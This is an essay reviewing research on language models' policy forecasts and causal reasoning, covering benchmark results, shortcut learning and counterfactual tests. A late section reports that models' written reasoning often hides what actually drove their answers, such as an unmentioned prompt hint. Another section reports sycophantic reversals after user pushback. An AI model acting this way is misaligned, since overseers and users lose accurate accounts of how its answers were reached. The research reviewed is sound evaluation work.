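A harder test is to compare forecasts with a review of earlier trials of the same intervention. For 47 combinations of intervention and outcome from older development research, such as the effect of cash transfers on school enrolment, Vivalt predicted each study's result from the other studies. After rescaling, because the older effects were larger, the reviews had a mean squared error of 0.035, compared with Astra's 0.021. The gap could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and the two sets of studies differ. A forecast only as accurate as a review would still be valuable where there are no earlier trials to review.

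### How well the ranges matched the results

For five of the six models Vivalt tested, the 80% ranges contained the published result between 75% and 83% of the time, close enough to 80% that chance could explain the difference. GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained the result only 65% of the time.

A forecaster could hit 80% overall by giving very wide ranges on four questions out of five and very narrow ones on the fifth, so that figure alone doesn't show that the ranges are useful. Vivalt therefore also checked whether wider ranges went with larger errors, and in general they did. This means a city could use the width of a range to decide whether a trial is worth its cost. If the predicted effect of a course is between 8 and 12 points, a trial probably won't change the city's decision, but if the range runs from −5 to 25, it could.

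The ranges can also change which policies look most promising. An agency that can tolerate some failures might pick interventions by the top of the range, the 90th percentile, instead of the mean. Switching to this rule would replace between 21% and 40% of the effects ranked in the top tenth, depending on the model. But the rule can favor interventions tested in small trials, because noisy results raise the 90th percentile even when an intervention isn't unusually promising.

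### Which policies the record covers

About one in ten of the questions from the plans made it into the final sample. The rest concern outcomes that the papers did not report, reported differently, or reported without enough detail to convert. Researchers may have tended to drop outcomes that turned out strangely, which would make the remaining questions easier than the ones a policymaker would ask, but the data don't show whether this happened.

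The plans also contain much more detail than an ordinary policy question. Vivalt chose detailed registrations, and longer ones tended to get more accurate forecasts, although the pattern varied with the model and the type of plan. Longer plans may come from better-run studies, so length may not be the cause. But a councillor who types one sentence about a training course leaves out details that Astra would have had, such as who is eligible, how long the course lasts, what the comparison group gets and when researchers measure employment.

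Most of the effects were modest. The zero benchmark predicts no effect for every experiment, so its mean squared error equals the average squared effect. The square root of that average is 0.20 SD, the same size as the effect of the city's training. We can therefore learn little from these results about interventions with very large effects, where a forecaster who expects an effect of ordinary size would be badly wrong.

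The largest gap concerns policies that change a whole economy. The papers cover subjects such as AI tutoring, reminders to take HIV medication, support for jobseekers and property tax appeals, but none estimates the effect of a minimum wage, an income tax rate or an interest rate. Most of these trials treated too few people to move prices or wages, so a model can forecast them well without working out what happens when everyone is treated. For the city, a good forecast of the lottery would not show whether 1,000 graduates would compete for the same vacancies. National policies also rarely produce a clean experiment, so forecasts about them are harder to make and to score.

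A language model can be less useful when data from the policy itself are available. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) fine-tunes models to play participants in behavioural trials and compares them with ordinary regressions fitted to the same training data. Across 72 comparisons covering effects, average outcomes and individual predictions, the language model was more accurate than the regression in 1 and less accurate in 26, with no detectable difference in the other 45. This doesn't contradict Astra's results, because Astra forecast effects directly instead of simulating participants. It agrees with Li and Ji's finding that a regression with access to real answers is hard to outperform. An agency that has run a pilot should probably start with a regression.

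### Human forecasts as the alternative

Vivalt responds to worries about replacing trials with forecasts by arguing that decision-makers often have no trial to use. A randomised experiment may still be the best evidence, but where none exists, the model only has to improve on people's guesses. This argument depends on how well people guess, and there is plenty of evidence on that.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results, made by more than 4,700 people on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post studies for others to predict. On average, the forecasters expected larger effects than the studies found, the same kind of error that GPT-4 made. Their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects were larger. Academics did slightly better than other people, but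 expertise in a study's field made no difference.

People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate, whereas the models' errors tended to be smaller when their forecast ranges were narrower. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because the first is about differences between people and the second is about differences between questions. Still, an official deciding whom to believe would be unwise to choose the most confident adviser.

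Averaging many people's forecasts makes them much more accurate. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts forecast the effects of 15 treatments, and their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. The average was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A government department usually asks only one expert or a few, so a model that only matched a large panel's average would still be more accurate than most of the advice officials get, and it costs far less than assembling the panel.

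GPT-4 predicted the results of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions about as well as 119 human experts. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, report that its predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the experts. The correlation was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, its predecessor, so the ability appeared within a single generation of models.

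Matching the experts may not be a high standard. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) finds that behavioural scientists forecast no better than simple rules, and often worse, and that they consistently overestimate how well behavioural interventions work. This is a reason to include crude benchmarks, such as predicting zero, in every test. It also makes Vivalt's comparison more favourable to the models, since Astra clearly beat its crude benchmarks. However, Vivalt did not ask people the 862 questions, so the size of Astra's advantage over a human guess on those studies is unknown.

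Officials can combine human and model forecasts. In the *Nature* study, as Bickley reports, GPT-4's predictions and human forecasts were more accurate together than either was alone. But people and models can share a bias, which averaging doesn't remove. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts towards smaller effects and giving more weight to forecasters with a good record. If past forecasts for similar programmes had been twice as large as the actual effects, a panel's estimate of 20 points for the training course would be reduced to 10.

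## Reasoning from stated causal rules and about surprising policies

Vivalt's results show that models can forecast experiments they have never read about, but the results don't show how. A model may work out what a policy changes and trace the consequences, or it may adjust the findings of similar studies in its training text. Either approach could work for a training course, which resembles many earlier ones. The second is riskier for a policy without close precedents, or one whose effect is the opposite of what most people expect.

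### The causal parrots dispute

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models get causal questions right by reciting facts from their training text. They start from the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that observations almost never determine the effect of an intervention without causal assumptions. A model in training only observes text, but that text may state the causal assumptions, so the model could still learn from it what an intervention would do.

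They use the example of chocolate and Nobel prizes. Countries that eat more chocolate per person have more laureates per person, with a correlation of 0.79. The national figures alone can't show whether a chocolate subsidy would produce more laureates. A model that has read an article explaining that wealth drives both can correctly predict that the subsidy would fail, without analysing any figures.

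Zečević and colleagues conjecture that models answer causal questions correctly only by repeating statements from their training data. To prove this, they would have to find the relevant statements in that data and show that repeating them was the best way to reduce prediction errors, which they consider close to infeasible. Their tests are small and mostly use old models. On 20 questions about chains of causes, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, GPT-3 got 45% right, while always answering yes would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got all 20 right, but an earlier version of the paper was online before GPT-4 was trained, so it may have seen the questions.

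Around the same time, Emre Kıcıman and co-authors reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that language models scored highly on causal tasks. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) puts their score on counterfactual questions at 92% and notes that the scenarios were synthetic or drawn from common sense. That score doesn't refute the parrot argument, because many of the common-sense facts the models needed could have been in their training data.

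Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) give a stronger reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They respond to Pearl's claim that a system that learns only from observed data can't get beyond association. They argue that text isn't purely observational because it includes reports of experiments. A trial's results are still experimental data when someone reads the paper instead of running the trial.

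Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a learner can pick up a method for finding causes by imitation alone. They trained a neural network to copy an expert working with systems of five linked variables, A to E. In each system, the expert changed every variable to see what else moved, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The links differed between systems, but D never influenced E in training, even indirectly. In the test, the network had to raise E in systems where D was a major influence on it. It did almost as well as possible, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than rules based on correlations did.

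This counts against the idea that a passive learner can only repeat causal facts it has seen, since the training data never contained a link from D to E. But the network wasn't a language model. When Lampinen and colleagues gave a similar text puzzle to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, it handled an unfamiliar cause only if the examples in the prompt included explanations or written-out reasoning.

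The network also ran its own experiments during the test, and follow-up work showed that it needed them. A language model asked about a new tax has no economy to experiment on, so it has to use causal facts from its training or from the prompt. Both sides of the dispute accept that text contains such facts. To test whether a model can do more than repeat them, researchers give it rules it can't have read before and ask what follows.

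### Inferring, changing and recomputing

Calculating a counterfactual from a causal model takes three steps: abduction, action and prediction. In abduction, you infer the hidden conditions from what actually happened. In the action step, you set one variable to a new value, as with the do-operator. In prediction, you recompute everything that depends on that variable, keeping the hidden conditions as they were.

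Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, describe a student who has no tutoring, studies 5 hours a week and scores 78 in an exam. What would she have scored with tutoring? They give the answer as 85. The two rules below are invented to reproduce it, with X for tutoring (1 if she has it, 0 if not), M for weekly hours of study and Y for the score:

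M = 3 + 4X + U₁
Y = 65 + 3X + M + U₂

As in the city's model, the U terms stand for everything else, and here each averages zero across all students.

The abduction step uses her observed hours and score to solve for U₁ and U₂. She had no tutoring and studied 5 hours, so 5 = 3 + U₁ and U₁ is 2, meaning she studies 2 hours more than the average untutored student. She scored 78, so 78 = 65 + 5 + U₂ and U₂ is 8, meaning she scores 8 points more than her hours would predict.

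*Action.* Set X to 1.

*Prediction.* She would study 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 hours and score 65 + 3 + 9 + 8 = 85, a gain of 7 points.

Without abduction, the prediction for this student would be the average for tutored students, who study 7 hours and score 75. That is 3 points below her actual 78, so tutoring would seem to lower her score, although under these rules it helps everyone. A model that generates a plausible description of a typical tutored student would make the same mistake. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes answers that skip abduction as "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

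Sometimes what happened doesn't reveal the hidden conditions. Suppose a jobseeker gets a post only if there is a vacancy and she holds a certificate. She had no certificate and got no post. Whether a certificate would have helped depends on whether there was a vacancy, which nobody recorded. *CausalT5k* (2026) includes such questions, labels the correct answer "conditional", and treats a plain yes or no as a reasoning failure. The next two tests, CLadder and CounterBench, accept only yes or no.

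### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder, from 2023, is the best-known test of reasoning from stated causal rules. It has 10,000 questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a program works out the correct answers from causal diagrams, and the questions are then put into ordinary English. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains that a model is supposed to extract the causal structure from the text and then calculate the answer. Early models did poorly at this task.

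The program can keep producing new questions, so memorising old ones shouldn't help. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions and gave them to a range of models. They also trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features such as question length, certain phrases and a few of the numbers.

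| Accuracy (%) | All questions | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | 71.0 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 81.4 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Random forest | 86.8 | 48.6 |

"With reasoning" means that the model works through the problem before it answers. Random guessing would score about 50%.

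The random forest does not model causation, but it scores higher over the whole test than GPT-5.5 without reasoning because the program that writes the questions leaves patterns in them. Many questions about average effects begin with two probabilities, and comparing them is enough to answer, regardless of the causal diagram. In questions about collider bias (a misleading association that appears when you select cases by a shared effect), the correct answer depends only on whether the question uses "affect" or "not affect".

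When Clarke and colleagues then removed the causal structure and background conditions from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still beat chance by 11 to 21 points. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" in one question took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned CLadder's patterns from the many copies of its data online. Four smaller models that started near chance reached more than 94% accuracy after training on 16,000 public examples, so the patterns are easy to learn.

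This is a good reason to distrust high scores on CLadder, but it doesn't show that the models can't reason causally. A statistician who had to answer yes or no without the diagram would probably compare the two probabilities too, and would usually be right. GPT-5.5 also scored 94% on the deterministic counterfactuals, which state fixed rules and ask what would happen if one event changed. The random forest did no better than chance on these questions, so its shortcuts can't explain GPT-5.5's score, although GPT-5.5 may have found others.

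### Following the rules in CounterBench

*CounterBench*, by Chen, Singh and colleagues, tests only counterfactuals with fixed rules. Its 1,200 questions each link five to nine events, which have made-up names such as Kelp and Ziklo so that general knowledge doesn't help. In a short question of this kind, Kelp causes Ziklo, and Ziklo and Morb together cause Fenn. Would Fenn occur without Kelp? The answer is no, because Ziklo would not occur. Harder questions change several events, add an observation or include a confounder. The correct answer is yes for half of the questions.

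| Accuracy (%) | Plain question | CLadder's prompt | CounterBench's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.6 | 49.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6 | 59.0 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 | 89.9 |

CLadder's prompt tells the model to identify the causal diagram and the type of question, then derive the answer. With that prompt, 86% of the mistakes came from working out the consequences, after the model had identified the causal links correctly. Chen and colleagues' prompt takes the model through abduction, action and prediction one event at a time, and has it check each result at the end. Most of these models, all from 2024 or earlier, could therefore apply the rules fairly reliably if someone told them how.

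Clarke and colleagues gave 2026 models the same questions with a prompt that asked for a one-word answer. GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% with reasoning and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1%, both no better than guessing. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that skill at CLadder doesn't transfer. But both models had scored over 93% on CLadder's own deterministic counterfactuals, and much weaker models reached about 90% on CounterBench with better instructions, which the newer models didn't get. The failure may therefore come from how the newer models read the question or from the one-word limit, rather than from an inability to apply the rules.

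CounterBench has shortcuts too. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, got 79.1% of CounterBench's questions right, so even a high score on CounterBench would be weak evidence of causal reasoning.

### Where the reasoning breaks down

To find where models go wrong, Yang and colleagues divided counterfactual reasoning into four tasks: identify the variables, draw the links between them, spot which variable the question changes, and infer the result. For each task, the model received the correct answers to the earlier ones, so that mistakes couldn't carry over. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, on 11 datasets that covered text, images, code and mathematics. In one dataset, the "counterfactual" was arithmetic in a different number base.

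The models were good at drawing links, mostly scoring above 90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and invented items. But the task was made easier because they already had information on which variable was the cause, which was the outcome, which came before both and which lay between them, and the links follow almost by rule from those roles. An analyst asked by a city about a new policy would have to work out the roles first.

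Inferring the result was harder, even with the correct diagram. GPT-5's outcome scores ranged from 69 on a code dataset to 88 on everyday what-if questions. Llama 4 Scout, a smaller open model, scored between 39 and 64. This fits CounterBench's finding that most mistakes happen when the model works out the consequences. Combining software that identifies the variables with prompts that ask for more reasoning raised the outcome scores by 5 to 14 points.

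Some of the mistakes are debatable. In one question, a person collapses while running a marathon, and the expected link between the two is dehydration. One prompting method led models to suggest overexertion or a lack of training instead. Yang and colleagues attribute these answers to overthinking, but a doctor might well accept either one.

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 220 open-ended questions about society, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Such questions rarely have a single correct chain of causes, so the grading doesn't require one. GPT-5.4 breaks each answer into causal links, checks that the text supports every link, and scores the answer against a list of requirements for that question. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1.

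GPT-5.5 scored 73 on the check of causal links for science and technology but 57 for history and society, the area closest to policy. A link passes if the answer states it explicitly, whether or not it is true, so a confident and thorough explanation of something that would never happen could score well. To check predictions against actual results, researchers need policies whose results are known.

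### Forty policies with published results

Yanjie He collected 40 findings from economics and social science, on subjects from minimum wages to gun laws, and classified each as obvious, ambiguous or surprising. Two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5) answered a question about each finding ten times with each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials.

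In 26 of the cases, the possible answers were that an outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same, and the model's accuracy was 69.3%. The other 14 cases had yes-or-no answers. The model's accuracy on these was 98.7%, but the correct answer to all 14 was no, so always answering no would have scored 100%.

One of the two hardest cases was a fine for parents who collected their children late from daycare centres in Israel. The fine increased lateness because it turned a moral obligation into something parents could pay for. The models got this right only 39% of the time. The other case was American right-to-carry laws, which let people carry concealed handguns. The source study found that these laws increased violent crime, and the models' answers matched that finding 38% of the time. Researchers still dispute the laws' effect, so a "wrong" answer may be defensible.

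The results by prompt, for the 26 cases that asked for a direction, were as follows.

| Prompt | All 26 cases (%) | 8 surprising cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short question | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53.3 | 64.7 |
| Think step by step | 93.1 | 83.8 |
| Structured template | 94.0 | 85.0 |
| "Some analysts argue" there was no effect | 34.2 | 41.6 |

Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 26.7 points on obvious cases but by 13.8 points on surprising ones. He calls this a paradox and suggests an explanation from psychology, that people can override fast intuitions with slow, deliberate thought, while the models' written reasoning stays partly anchored to a first guess. Asking ten times and taking the most common answer barely helped on surprising cases, so the mistakes weren't random.

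But averaged over the five prompts, the models got 68.2% of the obvious cases right and 69% of the surprising ones. If intuition were the main problem, they should have done much better on the obvious cases, where intuition gives the right answer.

### A question that reverses the answer

Another possible explanation is the wording of the questions, which ask what would have happened if the policy had *not* been implemented. The daycare fine increased lateness, so the correct answer is "decrease". A model can therefore answer incorrectly either because it has the effect wrong or because it fails to reverse it.

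| What the model believes about the fine | Does it reverse the direction? | Answer | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased lateness | Yes | Decrease | Right |
| It increased lateness | No | Increase | Wrong |
| It reduced lateness | Yes | Increase | Wrong |
| It reduced lateness | No | Decrease | Right |

A model that has learned the study's result correctly still answers wrong if it fails to reverse the direction, while a model that has the effect backwards and also fails to reverse it answers correctly. If the model had learned the effects of obvious and surprising policies equally well, failing to reverse the direction would cause as many mistakes on one kind as on the other, which could explain why the overall scores are so similar.

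Failing to reverse the direction could also produce much of the paradox. Suppose a model predicts the correct effect in every obvious case and in 84% of the surprising ones. With a short prompt it fails to reverse the direction in its answer 27% of the time, and with a step-by-step prompt it always reverses it. Its accuracy on obvious cases rises from 73% to 100%. On surprising cases it rises from about 66% (0.84 × 0.73 + 0.16 × 0.27) to 84%. The gain is 27 points in one group and 18 in the other, even though the model predicts the same policy effects under both prompts. The published results don't show how often models made this error, so this rival explanation is unproven. Asking directly whether the fine raised or lowered lateness would distinguish between the two explanations.

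Step-by-step prompts still helped on surprising cases and are probably worth using when asking a model about a policy. But the best model, GPT-5.2, avoided most of the mistakes, whatever their cause, leaving little for a prompt to fix. It scored 96.3% overall and 94.5% on the surprising cases that asked for a direction, averaged over all five prompts, including the misleading one. GPT-4.1, released some months earlier, scored 43.2% on those cases.

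The prompt about sceptical analysts lowered accuracy the most, from 70% to 41.6% on surprising cases and from 72% to 34.2% across all 26 cases, so surprising findings weren't especially vulnerable. The paper describes this prompt as a fictitious "analyst consensus", but its wording is that "some analysts argue" the policy had no meaningful effect. The prompt may also have confused the models, because it contains a yes-or-no question about whether the outcome would have been essentially the same, but the answer has to be "increase", "decrease" or "no significant change". Even so, an official who mentions a colleague's doubts in a prompt should expect them to influence the answer. Telling the model that it was an expert also lowered accuracy, and 65% of the mistakes with that prompt were answers of "no significant change".

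The division between obvious and surprising findings is uncertain. One person made it. Three annotators who predicted the results without seeing them agreed only weakly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They got 25 or 26 of the 40 cases right (63% to 65%), slightly below GPT-4.1's overall 67.6%. The surprising group also contains 13 of the 14 questions whose answer is always no, so comparisons that include them mix up how surprising a finding is with how the question was asked.

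### Recall or reasoning

All 40 findings are prominent, because He selected studies that models had probably seen in training. GPT-5.2 could have scored 96.3% by remembering them, so its score isn't evidence that it can work out the effect of an unfamiliar policy.

He argues that models don't simply reproduce published findings, because their accuracy was unrelated to how often other researchers had cited a study. The daycare paper is among the most cited in behavioural economics, and the models still did badly on it. This is weak evidence against recall, because citations only roughly indicate how often a finding appears in training text, and 40 well-known studies may differ too little in familiarity for an effect to be detected. A model could also have learned the daycare result and still answered wrongly by failing to reverse it.

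The study shows that the same models, asked about the same famous policies, can be right 94% or 34% of the time depending on the prompt, which matters to anyone who relies on a single answer. The study can't show whether a model could have predicted a surprising result or only reproduced it from its training data. Testing that would require surprising results that came out after the model's training cutoff. The results behind Vivalt's questions came out after the cutoff, so researchers could start by sorting the questions by how far each result departed from people's forecasts.

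## Tests that separate causal reasoning from storytelling

A correct answer about one policy reveals little about how a model reached it, so a better test is to ask again with one fact changed. Suppose a model predicts that a training course will raise employment. A causal reasoner would change its answer if the prompt added that the city has no vacancies, but not if it added that the classroom is blue. A storyteller gives whatever answer sounds likely, so it may ignore the lack of vacancies or change its answer because of the classroom's colour. Both labels describe a model's behaviour, which can differ from one question to another.

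Researchers need both edits that should change the model's answer, such as the one to the vacancies, and edits that should not, such as the one to the paint. With only one kind, a model could pass by always changing its answer or by never changing it.

### Changing the facts but keeping the wording

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 short moral scenarios by editing a few letters or words in each. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the edited scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both versions.

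| Edit | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

On the original scenarios, the models' ratings correlated almost perfectly with the average human ratings. Editing the scenarios moved human ratings by an average of 2.20 points but GPT-4o mini's by only 0.42. The ratings from CENTAUR, a model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25 points. Agreement on the original scenarios was therefore poor evidence that the models were responding to the same things as people.

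None of these models is current, and moral ratings aren't predictions of effects. A failure on this test shows that a model can fail to respond to the one word that matters. Responding correctly to that word would not show that the model could predict what a changed policy would do.

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to economics by keeping the policy and changing the setting. In one question, the model is given the finding of a field experiment on insurance subsidies in Jiangxi, China, and has to say how subsidies affected take-up on an insurance exchange elsewhere. The possible answers are an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or mixed effects. The paper tests 19 models on 415 such pairs of settings, drawn from published studies, with these average scores.

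| Information about other studies | Accuracy where the two studies agree (%) | Accuracy where they differ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 55.8 |
| An unrelated finding | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| The finding from the first setting | 87.7 | 44.3 |

When the two studies in a pair had different results, showing the models the first study's finding lowered their accuracy by 11.5 points, because they tended to carry it over to the second setting. Over all the pairs, the models were right 74.8% of the time, while copying the first study's result would have scored 70.1%. The failure isn't universal, since the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 80.6% of the differing pairs right.

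A wrong answer isn't always a failure of reasoning, either. Two studies can reach different results by chance or because their methods differ, and the description of the setting may not explain the difference. In a small comparison, economists got only 47% of such pairs right, while the proprietary models got 36% right on the same questions.

### Changing the wording but keeping the facts

The unrelated finding in the table tests for the opposite error. Including it lowered the models' accuracy by about 4 points, whether or not the two main studies agreed. The effect is small on average, but one irrelevant word can have a large effect in a particular case. For example, removing "hard" from "hard-working" reversed GPT-5.2's answers on CLadder.

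Newer language models have done well when the whole story changes. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates data-analysis problems from hidden causal models and presents each as a story about a subject such as farming. Results were stable when the story and variable names changed but the causal diagram stayed the same, which suggests that the language models weren't relying on familiar cause-and-effect pairs. In other cases, a stable answer may only mean that the model has memorised a result and recognises it in any wording.

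A user's disagreement alone shouldn't change a model's causal judgment, because it adds no causal evidence. In *CausalT5k*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96.7% of 304 causal claims correctly at first, but only 27.3% after the user pushed back. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%. In work by He, a prompt about sceptical analysts exposed a similar weakness. Li and Ji's edits to climate messages included a rewording and changes of meaning. This is a good design because it can catch models that react to wording alone and models that miss a change in meaning.

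### Undoing a change

If you change one fact in a question and then change it back, the original answer should return. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, call this double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, writes and answers a changed version, then writes and answers a version that reverses the change:

Ŷ(0) → do(T = 1) → Ŷ(1) → do(T = 0) → Ŷ′(0).

The model passes if Ŷ(0) = Ŷ′(0). For example, someone who works 5 hours at $12 an hour earns $60. With 2 extra hours she earns $84, and without them she earns $60 again. A model fails if it subtracts the 2 hours from her usual 5 and answers $36.

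This test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, which makes it attractive for untried policies. But a model can give consistent answers that are wrong. Lin and colleagues tested six small open models on school mathematics, competition mathematics and short computer programs. Most of the models were more accurate than consistent on the school problems, while the reverse was generally true on the programs. In one failure, a model that was supposed to undo a change restated it instead.

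They also used the test to improve answers by drawing new responses until the first and third answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. The resampling raised accuracy on altered school problems for most of the models but had mixed results on altered programs.

Lin and colleagues argue that getting the third answer right depends on getting the second right. That seems too strong, because the third question restores the original, and a model can answer it without understanding the change in between. A model that ignores every change also passes, because it gives the same answer three times. In their standard setup, the model gives all three answers in one continuous response, so it can copy the first. They suggest separate runs where copying is a concern. A useful version for policy would also check that the second answer changes when it should.

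### Explaining a result that never happened

People often judge a prediction by whether its explanation makes sense. Researchers can test whether this is safe by giving the model a false result, asking it to explain why that result happened, and comparing the explanation with one for the true result. A model that reasons causally should reject the false result, or at least have more difficulty explaining it, while a model that only tells plausible stories can explain both equally easily.

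*Phantom Evidence* (2026) sets out the relevant arithmetic for scientific claims in general:

odds of truth after reading = odds before × P(convincing | true) / P(convincing | false).

Suppose a prediction has a 50% chance of being right, and 90% of the explanations for true results are convincing. If 30% of the explanations for false results are convincing, the ratio of the two rates is 3, and a convincing explanation raises the chance that the prediction is right to 75%. If 90% of the explanations for false results are convincing, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 50%.

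Lee and colleagues ran a related experiment but did not measure how convincing the models' explanations were. In each pair of studies, they falsified the first study's result without telling the models. The models' average accuracy in predicting the second study's result fell below 60%, and in 49% of cases a model's prediction depended on which false result it received. When a false result turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, 13.6% of the explanations newly contradicted the model's own answer, compared with 2.2% when the prediction stayed correct. Checking for contradictions would therefore miss most of these mistakes.

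A sensible analyst also gives weight to a reported finding, so a model that accepts a false premise is not necessarily storytelling. The economists who took this test scored 23%, compared with 50% for the proprietary models. A fluent explanation of a result that contradicts other facts in the same prompt is stronger evidence of storytelling.

### Asking for an effect that the information can't determine

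A causal reasoner should also recognise when the available information doesn't identify an effect. Leban and colleagues describe farmers who receive a subsidy for irrigation. Whether they irrigate also depends on how easily water passes through their soil, which is unmeasured and directly affects erosion. The correct answer is therefore that the data don't identify the average effect of irrigation on erosion.

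All twelve models tested recovered the causal diagram from a story almost perfectly, but they differed widely in how often they detected that an effect was not identified. On an exam designed to resemble real causal analyses, GPT-6 Astra abstained correctly 95.8% of the time, compared with 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. These percentages come from about 16 questions, each asked three times. Fable's score may also be too low because Anthropic's safety filters blocked some of its answers. On a harder exam that left out stories likely to trigger the filters, Fable scored 84.1%.

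The most tempting mistake involved an instrument, such as the subsidy, which influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. Economists use instruments to estimate effects, but they need further assumptions to get the average effect for everyone. A model that gives a number may rely on an unstated assumption of this kind. An analyst could defend the number if the assumption were stated.

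Refusing to answer counts in a model's favor only if it also answers when it can. In *CausalT5k*, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of invalid causal claims but accepted only 40% of valid ones. *SILICA* (2026) tests whether models can tell when examples of an invented language leave a word's meaning open. It warns that indiscriminate refusal can look accurate when most questions are unanswerable. A test therefore needs to pair each unanswerable question with a version that supplies the missing fact.

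A useful refusal is also more specific than a call for further research. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) uses the term "wise refusal" for a response that acknowledges the gap, specifies the missing information and sets out what would follow under each plausible way of filling it. For the irrigation question, such a response might include a request for soil measurements and an explanation of how they would change the analysis.

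### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

The reasoning that many models write out before they answer may not be what produced the answer, so reading it is not a reliable substitute for these tests, though it seems easier. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that relied on a hint in the prompt mentioned doing so less than 20% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) illustrates the problem with a misleading hint that changes the model's answer while the written reasoning stays nearly the same.

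*Faithfulness as Information Flow* gives three properties that would make a model's reasoning better evidence. The reasoning should be sufficient, meaning a reader can predict the answer from it; complete, meaning nothing else in the prompt influences the answer; and necessary, meaning that changing the reasoning changes the answer. A polished explanation can be sufficient without being necessary if the model settled on an answer first and then justified it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) adds that faithful reasoning can still be wrong, because a model may accurately report a bad argument it used.

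A model may reason soundly in writing and then give an answer that ignores that reasoning. Five models in *CausalT5k*, all from 2025 or earlier, named the flaw in a causal claim in 77% to 91% of cases, but in about half of all cases they named it and then failed to act on it in the final answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes the same problem with incomplete questions. Leading models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of them, and models sometimes noticed that information was missing but answered anyway.

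Written reasoning can still be useful. Step-by-step prompts raised accuracy in several of the experiments described earlier, so the steps must sometimes influence the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that their influence varies substantially by task. People have a similar weakness. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that healthy people routinely give plausible but false reasons for their choices.

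Written reasoning can still suggest what to test. A different paper titled *Position*, about making language models self-consistent, describes changing the factor that a model's reasoning treats as decisive and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. For example, if a model predicts that a course will work because the city has many vacancies, a tester can ask for the forecast again with few vacancies. If the forecast stays the same, the vacancies weren't decisive.

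### Accurate forecasts without causal understanding

A good forecast doesn't require a causal model. Suppose 20 earlier training courses raised employment by 6 to 12 percentage points, with an average of 9. A forecast of 9 for the next course will probably be close, even if the forecaster has no idea why training works. Vivalt's tests can't rule out this kind of averaging.

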